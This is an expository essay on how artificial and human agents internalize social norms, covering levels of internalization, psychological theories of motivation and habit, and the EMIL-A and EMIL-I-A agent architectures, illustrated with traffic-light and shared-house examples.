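# Norm Internalization in Artificial Agents: Types, Degrees, Causes and Cognitive Models

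## What does it mean for an agent to internalize a norm?

An agent internalizes a social norm when it comes to follow the norm without needing reward or punishment from others. Sociologists and psychologists have studied this process in people for more than a century, mostly as part of how children grow into a society. A smaller group of researchers, many of them at the Institute of Cognitive Science and Technologies in Rome, has tried to build it into software agents, which are programs that keep information about their surroundings, pursue goals and choose their own actions.

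A driver may stop at a red light because there is a camera and the fine would cost more than the minute saved is worth. The driver may also stop out of respect for the rule, or brake automatically while thinking about something else. The difficulty is that the driver stops in every case, so an observer cannot tell which of these happened.

Differences in why people comply with a norm become visible only when something in the situation changes. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Kelly describes someone who loves to drive fast and keeps below 55 miles an hour only to avoid a ticket. Where there are no police, that person speeds up, while a driver who respects the limit does not, or at least has less reason to. Habit shows up in a different situation, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. A driver who was weighing up the fine or thinking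 about the rule can take the officer into account, but one who brakes by routine must first interrupt the routine.

Experiments can test whether people follow a rule when nobody is watching, and the results are mixed. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had people move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Each participant started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions gave the rule, which was to wait for green, but also explained that moving as fast as possible earned the most. Nobody watched or punished the participants, and jumping the light hurt no one. Of 4,970 participants, 70% still waited. Among another 2,762, who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited.

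That rules out fear of a fine, but respect for the rule is not the only explanation left, because people can care about what others do and approve of even when they are alone. So Gächter and colleagues asked another group of about 160 people whether they would wait if few, some or most others disapproved of jumping the light. Only 19% would wait at every level of disapproval. Another 30% would wait once enough others disapproved, 29% would never wait, and the rest showed no consistent pattern. Even the 19% had first seen this rule only minutes earlier, so if they had internalized anything, it was more likely a general norm of following rules than this specific one.

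### Norms and the beliefs behind them

A social norm is a prescribed or forbidden way of behaving that spreads through a group together with the belief that it is prescribed or forbidden. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) uses a definition of this kind. The belief distinguishes a norm from a shared habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a shared habit that is not a norm, since people do it regardless of what others do or expect. A norm can also exist when few people follow it. The same entry describes a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Hardly anyone shared, but the norm of sharing explains why they hid.

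The law requires drivers to stop at a red light, but stopping is also a norm, since a law and a norm can have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) treats norms as informal rules even where a statute also states them, and gives the example of which side of the road to drive on. Stopping at red is a norm because drivers believe one must stop and expect each other to do so.

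A normative belief is an agent's belief that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for a given set of agents in a given context. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish three:

- The main normative belief is that the norm exists: drivers must stop at red.
- The belief of pertinence concerns whom the norm covers: I am driving, so it applies to me. A pedestrian on the pavement holds the main belief without this one.
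- The enforcement belief is that others reward compliance or penalise violation: if I run the light, I will probably get a fine.

An agent needs the main belief and the belief of pertinence to comply at all. A driver whose engine happens to stall at a red light has conformed by accident, and *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (Castelfranchi, 2013) holds that accidental conformity does not satisfy a norm. On the 2010 account, the enforcement belief supports the norm but is not part of what makes it a norm.

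*NormGym* (2026) instead defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour that is "backed by observable sanctions". It presents a grid world in which a newcomer has to work out the hidden norm of an established community. The definition suits this task because the newcomer has little evidence except how others behave and what happens to those who break the norm. It fits internalization less well, because a community where everyone has internalized a norm may have no violations, and so no penalties to observe. Under the 2010 definition, the norm can still exist in such a community.

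External enforcement here means any reward or penalty that comes from other agents, such as a fine, a frown or a loss of reputation. For the driver at the red light, a passenger's disapproval is therefore as external as the camera. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "external" more narrowly, for an authority outside the agent society, so agents who penalise or reward their peers do not count as external.

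### Goals that depend on beliefs

Beliefs alone do not make an agent act. Kelly gives the examples of a basketball fan who knows the rule book by heart but never plays, and a scholar who has mastered the norms of ancient Sparta. To act on a rule it knows, an agent also needs a goal, which Andrighetto and colleagues describe as an internal representation that both triggers and guides action. The agent represents a state of the world it wants and checks its progress towards that state while acting. For the driver, that state is a car stopped behind the line.

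Many goals hang on a belief. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to the beach tomorrow because they expect sun, and who drops the plan the moment they stop expecting it. This is a relativized goal: an agent holds it only because, and only as long as, the agent believes some particular thing. Castelfranchi has a compact notation for it, which in general form reads

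R-Goal *x p* (BEL *x q*)

or, in words, agent *x* has the goal *p* because, and as long as, *x* believes *q*.

A normative goal is a relativized goal in which *q* is a normative belief. The agent wants to do something because it believes a norm requires it. Such goals usually begin with an eye on enforcement. The agent believes that the norm exists and that breaking it has a price, compares the costs and benefits, and complies if compliance comes out ahead. With the notation one can write down exactly what changes when the driver internalizes the norm:

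- Before: R-Goal *driver stop* (BEL *driver* (a norm requires stopping, and running the light brings a fine))
- After: R-Goal *driver stop* (BEL *driver* (a norm requires stopping))

The goal has the same content in both lines, but in the "after" line it rests on one belief instead of two. Without the camera, the "before" driver no longer has a reason to stop, while the "after" driver still does. If the rule is repealed, neither driver has a reason to stop.

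A program can represent this difference only if it stores beliefs and goals separately and records which goal depends on which belief. The BDI architecture is attractive for this reason. It is an agent design that keeps beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions in separate data structures and uses them to produce action. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the underlying theory in the 1980s as an account of human planning, and computer scientists soon adapted it for building software. At the junction, a BDI driver has beliefs (the light is red, the norm exists, it covers me) and competing goals (arrive on time, comply with the norm). It compares the goals and selects one, which becomes an intention, meaning a goal it is now carrying out. Here it selects compliance and brakes. EMIL-I-A, the agent that Andrighetto and colleagues built to internalize norms, is a BDI agent.

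### Two definitions of internalization

Andrighetto and colleagues take their definition of internalization from the psychologist Justin Aronfreed, who wrote in 1968 that it occurs to the extent that "a norm's maintenance has become independent of external outcomes". The consequences that sustain the behaviour then come from inside the person. They also define the process as a mental operation that takes social norms as inputs and outputs new terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake.

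The driver's goal is terminal because it serves no further purpose, even though it depends on the belief that a norm exists. The driver stops out of respect for the rule, and would give up the practice after learning that the rule no longer existed.

The two definitions fit the respectful driver equally well, but they differ on the driver who brakes while thinking about dinner. Aronfreed's definition covers this driver if the habit would persist without the camera. It is much less clear whether the driver has a new terminal goal, since they don't seem to consider any goal at all. Andrighetto and colleagues deal with this by allowing several types and levels of internalization, including automatic braking, and by requiring that the agent be able to take back control when the police officer waves it on.

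It is harder to say whether a norm followed out of guilt is internalized. The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted by Kelly, describes internalized norms as enforced partly by shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Aronfreed's definition also allows this, because guilt is not an external event. But Castelfranchi counts stopping purely to avoid feeling guilty later as a second-best way for the driver to follow the norm, in the same class as stopping to avoid a fine. Ideally, on this view, people obey a norm because they recognize it as a norm, not to avoid a penalty, whether external or internal. This stricter view is more faithful to the phrase "for its own sake", but it is close to untestable in people, who tend to feel both respect for the norm and guilt. A designer can easily separate the two in a program by leaving guilt out. Andrighetto and colleagues left emotions out of their 2010 model,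 while granting that they play a significant part.

### Where the idea comes from

Émile Durkheim, writing around 1900, held that society coerces its members and that they have internalized a norm once they stop feeling the coercion. In the 1930s and 1950s, Talcott Parsons built a theory of social order around internalization. In this theory, socialization from infancy onwards gives people a need to conform, so that they feel guilt or shame at the prospect of deviating and no longer require penalties from outside. Among psychologists, Jean Piaget studied how children's moral judgement develops, and Lev Vygotsky argued that everything internal in the higher mental functions was once external, by which he meant social. Vygotsky also admitted that only "the barest outline" of the process was known. Andrighetto and colleagues quote this remark and think that not enough had changed by 2010.

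Several predictions of Parsons's account have held up poorly. It predicts that people who have internalized their society's norms will act on their own convictions, regardless of what they expect of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews decades of social psychology in which stated convictions and conduct often diverge, and in which beliefs about what *other people* think one ought to do frequently predict conduct better. New norms can also form quickly among strangers, without long socialization. The entry concludes that Parsons may have described unconditional moral norms but not social norms in general. The traffic-light experiment supports this conclusion, since a modest share of people wait regardless and a larger share wait if enough others would mind. A model of internalization should therefore allow some agents to internalize some norms without assuming that all agents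 do.

None of these theories explains step by step what happens inside the person. Neither does the evolutionary work that revived the topic after 2000, in which Gintis and others asked why a capacity to internalize norms would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. They were asking about distal causes. The proximate causes are whatever happened in this driver's mind between the first driving lesson, with its anxious glances at the camera, and the tenth year of stopping without a thought. A good account of one kind of cause may not explain the other. For example, natural selection might have favoured internalization because it saves effort, but we would still not know which beliefs and goals change, in what order, or what triggers the change. Someone programming an agent can write the capacity in without explaining how it evolved, but they still have to specify the mental process,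 because the program must do something definite at each step.

### Why it matters for societies of agents

The practical argument for internalization is that surveillance is expensive and incomplete. A city cannot put a camera at every junction, and a driver who stops only for cameras will run red lights where there are none. Conte and Andrighetto (2010), in *Internalizing Norms*, describe internalization as cheaper and more reliable than social control. Castelfranchi explains that people can hide from the police but hardly from themselves, so internal control misses very little, and society spends less on surveillance and on dealing with violations.

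The scale of recent agent societies makes this point more important. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) reports more than 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 12% active during the period studied. No central program directs them. Ruan uses Parsons's term "internalization" for the process by which governance rules become an agent's own dispositions, but expects some agents to treat any rule as an obstacle to get around, and wants enforcement that does not depend on goodwill. This seems right, because if internalization reduces the need for monitoring, it does so only for agents that have internalized the norm, and someone still has to identify them.

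A second benefit is that agents who internalize a norm tend to defend it, reproaching those who break it and reminding those who are about to. Castelfranchi explains this by the form of the goal. A norm is addressed to a whole class of agents, so someone who fully adopts the norm of stopping at red acquires the goal that *every* driver stop, and is disappointed, not merely surprised, when another car goes through. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had pointed out that a norm can collapse even where most people comply if nobody has a reason to act against the few who do not. Internalizers have that reason, so enforcement no longer depends entirely on the police.

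All of this also applies to bad norms. Castelfranchi stresses that an agent can fully obey a norm without understanding its purpose, in which case nothing guarantees that the norm serves the common good rather than the interests of those who issued it. Many human norms are wasteful or discriminatory and last for generations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* lists entrenchment and the exclusion of nonconforming agents among the possible results when norms emerge in agent societies without oversight. Both would be harder to undo if agents complied even when unwatched and corrected their neighbours.

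## What types and degrees of internalization are there?

How hard an internalized norm is to undo depends on what keeps the agent following it. An agent that obeys out of respect for a rule has no reason to continue once the rule is gone, but one that has come to like the behaviour, or performs it without thinking, may carry on. In 2015, EMIL-I-A's designers used this difference to distinguish three levels of internalization, describing a norm as sinking deeper into the mind at each level and gradually losing its connection with the rule it came from.

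### Three levels

The shallowest level is the internalized normative goal, which depends only on belief in the norm. For example, a driver stops at a red light out of respect for the rule. The driver may still believe that running the light brings a fine, but that is no longer part of the reason for stopping. The driver does not weigh the fine against the time saved, but still makes decisions, because a stronger goal, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital, can override the goal of obeying the rule.

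At the intermediate level, the agent has an internalized goal, which began with a norm but no longer depends on the agent believing in that norm. The designers' example is someone who gives up meat for ethical reasons and eventually comes to dislike the taste. This person may still think that eating meat is wrong, but would avoid it even after changing their mind about the ethics. The sociologist Kingsley Davis wrote in 1949 of norms that have become part of a person, "not regarded objectively or understood or felt as a rule". The agent can still make a decision at this level, since a hungry vegetarian with nothing else to eat can weigh hunger against distaste.

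Andrighetto and colleagues described a similar case in 2010. A smoker who manages to follow a norm against smoking notices after a few days that food has regained its taste, and so gains a reason to abstain that is independent of the norm. The example fits awkwardly with their definition of internalization as a process that produces terminal goals, because the ex-smoker abstains in order to enjoy food. A goal can evidently become independent of a norm without becoming an end in itself, and that independence is enough for the goal to count as internalized.

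The deepest level is automated compliance, where a cue triggers the action and the agent makes no decision. A red light, for example, sets off movements that the driver could hardly describe. The driver may still hold all the same beliefs about the norm and the fine, but none of them is the reason for braking on this occasion. The modeller Joshua Epstein calls this state thoughtless conformity and equates internalization with it. In EMIL-I-A, it is one level among several, and an agent can return from any of them to deliberation.

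### One agent in four states

The vegetarian in the designers' example starts from a personal conviction, so the example leaves out the stage at which other people enforce a norm. Suppose instead that a student who enjoys meat moves into a shared house. The house has a rule against eating meat, at home or anywhere else, and the housemates collect five pounds for every lapse they discover. Castelfranchi's notation for relativized goals can describe the student's first three states, but not the last:

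- Sanction-avoidance: R-Goal *student avoid-meat* (BEL *student* (the house forbids meat, and a lapse costs five pounds)). The student compares the price with the pleasure of a burger and usually goes without, but eats one on a weekend away, where no housemate will find out.
- Internalized normative goal: R-Goal *student avoid-meat* (BEL *student* (the house forbids meat)). The student now refuses burgers on weekends away as well. If the housemates vote to scrap the rule, the burgers return.
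- Internalized goal: R-Goal *student avoid-meat* (BEL *student* (meat tastes unpleasant)). The vote makes no difference, because the goal rests on a belief about meat and not on one about the house.
- Automated compliance: canteen door → walk to the vegetarian counter. This line contains no goal and no belief. The student turns towards the counter in the middle of a conversation and has a plate of lentils before thinking about lunch.

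A doctor might now tell the student to eat meat for a month to treat an iron deficiency. In the first three states, the student can weigh the advice against the five pounds, the house rule or the taste. In the automated state, the student may fully intend to follow the advice and still walk to the wrong counter. The table generalizes this case.

| State of the agent | Others stop enforcing the norm | The agent stops believing in the norm | Someone gives a competing instruction |
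|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction-avoidance | Stops complying | Stops complying, provided the penalties end with the norm | Compares the penalties and rewards on each side |
| Internalized normative goal | Continues | Stops complying | Weighs the instruction against the norm |
| Internalized goal | Continues | Continues | Weighs the instruction against its own goal |
| Automated compliance | Continues while the cue is present | Continues while the cue is present | Starts the routine anyway and has to interrupt it |

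If the student still complies when enforcement alone is removed, the student is not avoiding the fine, but could be in any of the other states. Removing the student's belief in the norm identifies an internalized normative goal. A competing instruction is needed to distinguish an internalized goal from automated compliance.

For an agent with a BDI architecture, a programmer can skip the tests and look up which belief each goal depends on. Internalization is harder to identify in people. A student who never hears that the fines have ended will keep avoiding meat for fear of them, and an observer could easily mistake this for internalization. Research on habits has run into the same problem. In a common type of experiment, people learn to press keys for a reward, the researchers make the reward worthless, and anyone who keeps pressing is counted as acting from habit. This follows the same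 logic as removing enforcement, although key-pressing is not a norm.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one day or three, then turned one of two money rewards into a loss. About 66% of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour, and longer training did not make students more likely to persist with the old behaviour. Those who adjusted least tended to still rate the devalued outcome highly, and misunderstanding the instructions also made persistence more likely. Most of what looked like habit was probably students pursuing something they still wanted. An experimenter who stops enforcing a norm therefore has to check that each participant believes enforcement has ended.

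Competing instructions reveal routines more clearly, especially when people have to hurry. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of just under 30 people the same 1,440 training trials over six days. Participants learned whether to answer each of four coloured buildings by phone or by bicycle. One group was then told that the correct answers for two of the buildings had changed. With between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on about 64% of the changed trials and 89% of the unchanged ones. With more than a second to prepare, they gave the old answers less often, by about 28 percentage points. The other group had to avoid answering buildings whose reward had lost its value, and extra time did not reduce their wrong presses. For the student, this suggests that the doctor's advice is the better test, and that slips are most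 likely when the queue is moving fast.

### How psychologists divide the same ground

Psychologists classified reasons for conformity decades before anyone programmed them into artificial agents. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, which here means something narrower than following a norm, the person conforms to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the person conforms to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, such as belonging to a group or resembling someone they admire. In internalization, the person conforms because the behaviour fits their own values.

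Kelman also tested the distinction in an experiment recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). Black college freshmen each listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as controlling rewards and punishments, another as attractive, another as credible, and the last as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker on their mind and due to see the answers, one with the speaker on their mind but not due to see them, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when that speaker would see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change whenever the speaker was on their minds, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

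Kelman's compliance closely matches sanction-avoidance, but his identification has no counterpart among the three levels. A student who avoids meat to feel like a real member of the house will also avoid it on weekends away. When only enforcement is missing, this student therefore behaves like someone with an internalized normative goal. But after moving out and losing touch, the student may well start eating meat again, even while believing that the rule still covers former housemates.

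The two classifications also use the word "internalization" differently. An agent with an internalized normative goal follows a norm because it is a norm, which Castelfranchi regards as the ideal form of obedience. People who have internalized a norm in Kelman's sense follow it because they agree with its content. Kelman points out that such people judge an authority's demands for themselves, so their conformity is more conditional, and that they are "excessively" socialized from the point of view of those in charge. A society interested only in control would do better with identification, which needs less surveillance than compliance and provokes fewer questions than internalization. The difference matters most for bad norms, because following norms out of agreement with their content gives some protection against bad ones, unlike respect for norms as such.

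Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s, has a finer range of motives. Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, call internalization "always a matter of degree" and describe four ways in which people regulate behaviour that they do not enjoy for itself:

- External regulation: rewards, threats or pressure from others control the behaviour. It is powerful but tends to fade when the pressure does.
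- Introjected regulation: the person applies the pressure internally, for example by making their self-esteem depend on success.
- Identified regulation: the person consciously accepts that the behaviour is worthwhile.
- Integrated regulation: the person accepts its worth, and this fits with their other values.

Ryan and Deci call external and introjected regulation "controlled", and identified and integrated regulation "autonomous". They expect autonomous motives to last longer without support. They cite a study that followed elite swimmers over time and found that these motives predicted who stayed in the sport.

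External regulation again corresponds to avoiding sanctions, but the other types match the three levels less well. Integration concerns how well a norm fits with everything else a person values, which the three levels do not measure. The student who respects the house rule has an internalized normative goal whether the rule fits with their other convictions or conflicts with most of them. The person who has come to dislike meat fits even less well. Ryan and Deci reserve integrated regulation for people who act because they endorse the value of an activity, and they treat acting out of interest or enjoyment as a separate kind of motivation. Avoiding meat because it tastes bad does not involve endorsing a value, so the level that EMIL-I-A treats as deeper than respect for the norm would fall outside Ryan and Deci's range of internalized motives.

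The accounts disagree most sharply about guilt. In the EMIL-I-A account, an agent with an internalized normative goal enforces the norm on itself through guilt, pride or loss of self-esteem, so guilt is a sign of internalization. Ryan and Deci classify complying to avoid guilt as introjection, which they consider controlled, like obedience under threat. Kelman links guilt and shame to identification, because they arise when people fail in a role, and expects people who violate their own values to feel regret or disappointment in themselves. Part of this conflict comes from failing to distinguish guilt as a motive for compliance, which Castelfranchi ranks with fear of a fine, from guilt felt after breaking a norm that the person follows for its own sake.

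Ordinary survey questions tend to miss that difference. Researchers often ask about personal norms, an individual's own beliefs about what behaviour is appropriate, but a person can answer "I feel I ought to" from conviction or from dread of feeling bad. *Norms for Environmentally Responsible Behaviour* (Thøgersen, 2006) therefore splits personal norms into introjected and integrated ones. Its survey in Denmark covered organic milk, energy-saving light bulbs, compostable kitchen waste and public transport. Integrated norms correlated most strongly with the conventional questions, but other kinds of norm also helped to predict the answers. A high score on a conventional question is therefore fair evidence of an integrated norm, but far from proof. The patterns also differed between the four behaviours, which suggests that the same people hold different norms in different ways.

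Thøgersen (2009), in *The Motivational Roots of Norms for Environmentally Responsible Behavior*, asked 206 people about buying organic food in one survey and 200 people about recycling in another. Both surveys measured how often respondents did these things, their personal norm, their subjective social norm (roughly, what they believe others expect of them), and their reasons and motives. Thøgersen reasoned that a norm people have integrated should be connected to many of their other reasons, while one they have merely taken over from others should be largely unconnected to them.

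The two kinds of norm differed in how firmly they were part of this network. Thøgersen concluded that truly internalized and integrated personal norms seem to guide environmentally responsible behaviour, with a partial exception for behaviour that takes very little effort, such as recycling in many places. Yet respondents reported much stronger personal norms about recycling than about organic food (averages of 6.01 and 3.58), and also recycled more often. A person can apparently feel strongly that they ought to do something without having connected it to much else they care about.

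Both surveys relied on self-reported behaviour, and correlations cannot show that the norms caused it. The questions about social norms were also less reliable than those about personal norms, which could have made social norms look weaker than they are. Thøgersen repeated the analysis with a single question for each kind of norm and found the same pattern, though with smaller effects.

### Is a habit an internalized norm?

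None of these psychological classifications includes automated compliance, because they sort people by their motives and, on one influential account, a habit has no motive at the moment of action. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) defines habits as learned dispositions to repeat past responses, which the context activates without a goal in between. Someone may start buying a newspaper with their morning coffee because they want the news. After enough mornings, seeing the barista is enough to prompt the purchase. The habit still serves the original goal, but the person no longer needs to have that goal in mind.

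Some of the evidence that habits do not work through goals comes from animals. A rat that has recently learned to press a bar for food soon stops if researchers spoil the food, whereas a rat with long practice keeps pressing for a time. Wood and Neal also report an experiment in which people learned to predict the weather from cards. Some learned by trial and error while counting tones, which favours habit, and others studied the cards with the answers, which favours explicit rules. The researchers then primed half of each group with the goal of achieving. The prime improved performance among those who had learned rules and worsened it among those who had formed habits. If habits worked through goals, strengthening a relevant goal should have helped both groups.

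Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, note that researchers have struggled to reproduce in people the shift from goal-directed action to habit that they see in animals. Some psychologists think that habits do involve goals. Aarts and Dijksterhuis found that students who often cycled were quicker to judge a bicycle a realistic way of reaching a place after being primed with a reason for going there, such as attending class. Wood and Neal reply that these students were judging cycling rather than actually cycling. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) rejects the general question of whether habits involve goals and asks which parts of the process depend on them. This is a sensible way to look at the driver, because a goal explains why the driver once learned to brake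 at red lights, and another goal can make the driver stop braking when a police officer waves them through, but neither has to cause the braking itself.

If Wood and Neal are right, automated compliance involves no new terminal goal and can count as internalization only on Aronfreed's definition. A more serious reason not to call it the deepest level is that an agent can reach it straight from sanction-avoidance, without ever respecting the rule or coming to like following it. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a driver who works out at every red light that stopping is better than risking a fine. After reaching the same answer often enough, the driver stops at red lights without calculating.

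A change of setting can disrupt an automatic routine. Wood and Neal cite a study of students who transferred to a new university, where everyday habits such as reading the newspaper broke down if the setting had changed, and the students' goals did not explain the disruption. A driver who complies automatically may similarly have to think again after moving to a country with unfamiliar junctions. One who automated a cost-benefit calculation will start looking for cameras, while one who automated respect for the rule will look for the local equivalent of a red light. A change of setting could therefore serve as a further test, and automated compliance would do worse on it than either of the supposedly shallower levels. It seems better to regard automation as a way of carrying out a norm, and to judge whether the agent has internalized the norm by the motive it falls back on when the routine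 fails.

### One scale or two?

The three levels form a single scale only if motives and automaticity change together. The case of the two drivers suggests that they can come apart, which gives a grid:

| Motive the agent falls back on | Decides each time | Acts on a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a penalty | Looks for the camera, then stops | Brakes without thinking, but looks for cameras in a new country |
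| Respect for the norm | Thinks of the rule and stops | Brakes without thinking, and looks for the rule in a new country |
| A goal of its own | Stops because it dislikes crossing traffic | Brakes without thinking, and stays cautious where no rule requires it |

Psychologists disagree about whether even motives alone lie on a single continuum. Some researchers combine answers about the different kinds of regulation into a relative autonomy index, a single score for how self-determined a person's motivation is. *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory* (Chemolli and Gagné, 2014) challenged the index's assumption of a single continuum. Later, pooled data from 486 samples and more than 205,000 people largely supported the predicted order, although the distances between the kinds of motivation varied from sample to sample.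 The evidence therefore gives reasonable support for ranking motives from more to less controlled, but less support for treating the ranks as equal steps. The ranking also does not measure whether a person acts automatically.

Research on habit and identity suggests that habits are not simply the deepest form of internalization, because people do not generally see their habits as part of who they are. In *Habit and Identity*, Verplanken and Sui (2019) collected earlier findings on the correlation between habit and measures of identity or personal importance. It was 0.69 for healthy eating and 0.49 for eating vegetables, but only 0.06 for eating fruit and close to zero for choice of transport. Habits of environmentally friendly behaviour had a correlation of 0.45 with personal norms, which is low enough that many people could have the habit without the norm, or the norm without the habit.

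Verplanken and Sui think a habit becomes part of the self if it serves an important goal or value. They asked participants to rate 80 behaviours by how often they did them and how well each reflected their true self. In a second study, the two ratings were more closely related when participants also had to say which values each behaviour would serve. Frequency is a rough measure of habit, because people can do something often and still think about it each time. Even so, the results are easier to explain if habits and values are separate but often go together.

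However, they are probably not fully independent. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* (2020) discusses a study suggesting that repeating an activity builds a stronger habit in people who enjoy it. The evidence is correlational, but it would make sense for motives to affect how quickly an agent automates a norm. The student who dislikes meat will choose the vegetarian counter every day, and so will have many more chances to form the habit than the student who fears the fine and will choose it only when a housemate is nearby.

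EMIL-I-A fits the grid better than the scale. Its designers say that the program covers only the internalized normative goal and leave the other two levels for future work. Yet an agent that has such a goal acts on it without deciding to, which combines the motive of the shallowest level with the automaticity of the deepest.

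## What must an agent's mind contain for a norm to become its own goal?

A norm starts as something that other people want, so an agent can internalize one only if it can adopt other people's goals. Castelfranchi's account of this begins with one person adopting another's goal and builds up to a citizen obeying a law. EMIL-A, the architecture that EMIL-I-A extends, implements much of this account as program modules.

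### Taking on someone else's goal

Castelfranchi calls the simplest case goal-adoption and defines it with the notation for relativized goals:

Goal-Adopt *x y p* = R-Goal *x p* (BEL *x* (GOAL *y p*))

Agent *x* adopts goal *p* from agent *y* when *x* has the goal because, and as long as, *x* believes that *y* has it. For example, a student gets up to shut a window because a housemate wants it shut, and sits down again if the housemate says not to bother. Adoption can be self-interested, as when a baker finds out what customers want and bakes it to make money. People may also adopt each other's goals because they need the same result, as when two people carry a sofa upstairs. In that case, cheating the other person would be self-defeating.

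Castelfranchi admits in a footnote that the formula is slightly too broad, because it also fits someone who sees a friend longing for a coat and starts to want one too. In the corrected version, *x* has the goal that *y* *obtains* *p*, meaning that *p* comes about and *y* knows it.

Adhesion is a stronger form of adoption in which *y* also wants *x* to take on the goal, and *x* does so partly for that reason. Ordinary help doesn't always involve adhesion, since someone can pay off a friend's debt without being asked, or even against the friend's wishes. Complying with a request, an order or a law involves adhesion because whoever issues it wants the other person to act on it.

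A norm differs from a personal request in applying to a whole class of agents. The agent's belief then has the form

BEL *x* (GOAL *y* (for any *z* in class *C*: DOES *z A*))

Here *y* is the group or authority behind the norm. If *x* also believes that it belongs to *C* (the belief of pertinence), it can derive the goal of doing *A*. On Castelfranchi's account, followers of a norm also monitor each other because the goal they have adopted concerns everyone in the class. A student who has adopted the goal that everyone in the house avoid meat has a reason to check the fridge for it. The student may also adopt the goal of punishing offenders, and will expect the other housemates to blame them too. On this account, people feel guilt when they apply the goal of punishing offenders to themselves.

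Obeying a norm leads to monitoring others less reliably than the formula implies. An agent could derive its own duty from the class-wide belief and adopt only that duty as a goal, without monitoring whether its housemates eat sausages. Castelfranchi adds a second reason for monitoring: people who bear the burden of a norm want others to bear it too. If people monitor for this reason, a student who has come to dislike meat should care less about the sausages than one who still misses burgers. If they monitor because of the class-wide goal, the two students should care equally, as long as both respect the rule.

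### Why an agent's own desires are not enough

Castelfranchi argues that norms create goals as well as constraining choices. Hardly anyone spontaneously wants to fill in a tax return, for example, so the goal of doing so comes from outside. Many agent designs exclude such goals because they treat every goal as something the agent desired in the first place. In these designs, a norm can only rule out options or make them less attractive. Castelfranchi concludes that a model of the mind needs more than beliefs, desires and intentions.

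A defender of desire-based designs could reply that people want to keep their money, and filling in the form avoids a fine. That explains the behavior, but only as sanction-avoidance. The defender could instead give the agent a general desire to obey norms, from which it can derive the goal of filling in the form. This reply is harder to dismiss, because Castelfranchi also writes of a goal of following norms. But the agent would still need to record which of its goals came from which norm, or it could not identify which ones to drop when a government abolishes a tax.

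The agent's ability to keep track of where a goal came from and which belief it depends on is important, and a designer can provide it with or without a separate component for duties. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, argues that traditional BDI models pay little attention to how desires become goals because they usually include only one of the two. Its extended design represents obligations, norms and desires explicitly and keeps all of them separate from goals. Andrighetto and colleagues disagree, partly over what the "D" in BDI stands for, and describe EMIL-A as a BDI-type architecture because its goals can begin with a normative belief as well as with a desire.

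### A norm's path through EMIL-A

EMIL-A came from a European project on how norms emerge. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes its three modules, for recognizing, adopting and complying with norms, and a mechanism that tracks how salient each norm is. The example is again the student who moves into a house where nobody is allowed to eat meat, this time on the first day.

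The agent must first recognise the norm. For each social input, it records who acted or spoke, what action was involved, what form the input took, and who received it. The form matters most, and it can be observed behaviour, a plain statement ("Anna doesn't eat meat"), a request ("Could you leave out the bacon?"), a statement using "must", "must not" or "may", or an evaluation ("It's wrong to eat meat"). Only the last two can start the recognition process. When a housemate says "You must not eat meat", the student forms a candidate belief that one must not eat meat, and from then on pays attention to weaker evidence, such as Anna eating lentils.

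If the share of people who comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief. The agent stores it on the normative board, a part of long-term memory that ranks norms by salience. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent forgets the candidate. When an input matches a norm already on the board, the agent updates that norm's salience instead.

An EMIL-A agent therefore acquires a norm only if it both hears people state the norm and sees them follow it. It would not infer a norm of drinking tea just because all its housemates drink tea, or a norm against eating meat because one housemate lectures about it while the others fry steak. This requirement sensibly keeps the agent from mistaking habits or one person's opinions for norms, but it fails for norms that people widely recognize and widely break. A newcomer among the starving Ik, who hid their prey to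 avoid having to share it, might be told about the duty to share but would see hardly anyone sharing. An EMIL-A agent in that position would forget the norm and so could not explain why people hid their prey.

The adoption module can turn the normative belief into a normative goal. According to Cecconi and colleagues, the agent adopts another's goal only if it expects this to help with a goal it already has. The student, for example, already wants to keep the five pounds that each lapse costs. Castelfranchi would class this as instrumental adoption, and so as second-best obedience. Andrighetto and colleagues agree that people are ideally meant to observe norms for the norms' own sake, but they have EMIL-A form a goal that depends on expected enforcement. The internalization module that they add in EMIL-I-A is designed to remove that dependence.

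Finally, the agent compares the normative goal with its other goals. If it chooses the normative goal, that goal becomes an intention and then an action. The agent may comply with the norm, defend it by telling off a housemate, or pass it on to the next person who moves in. In Cecconi and colleagues' version, when the agent chooses a more important goal, it suspends the other one until conditions change, so the student who gives in to a burger on Saturday can still have the goal of avoiding meat on Sunday.

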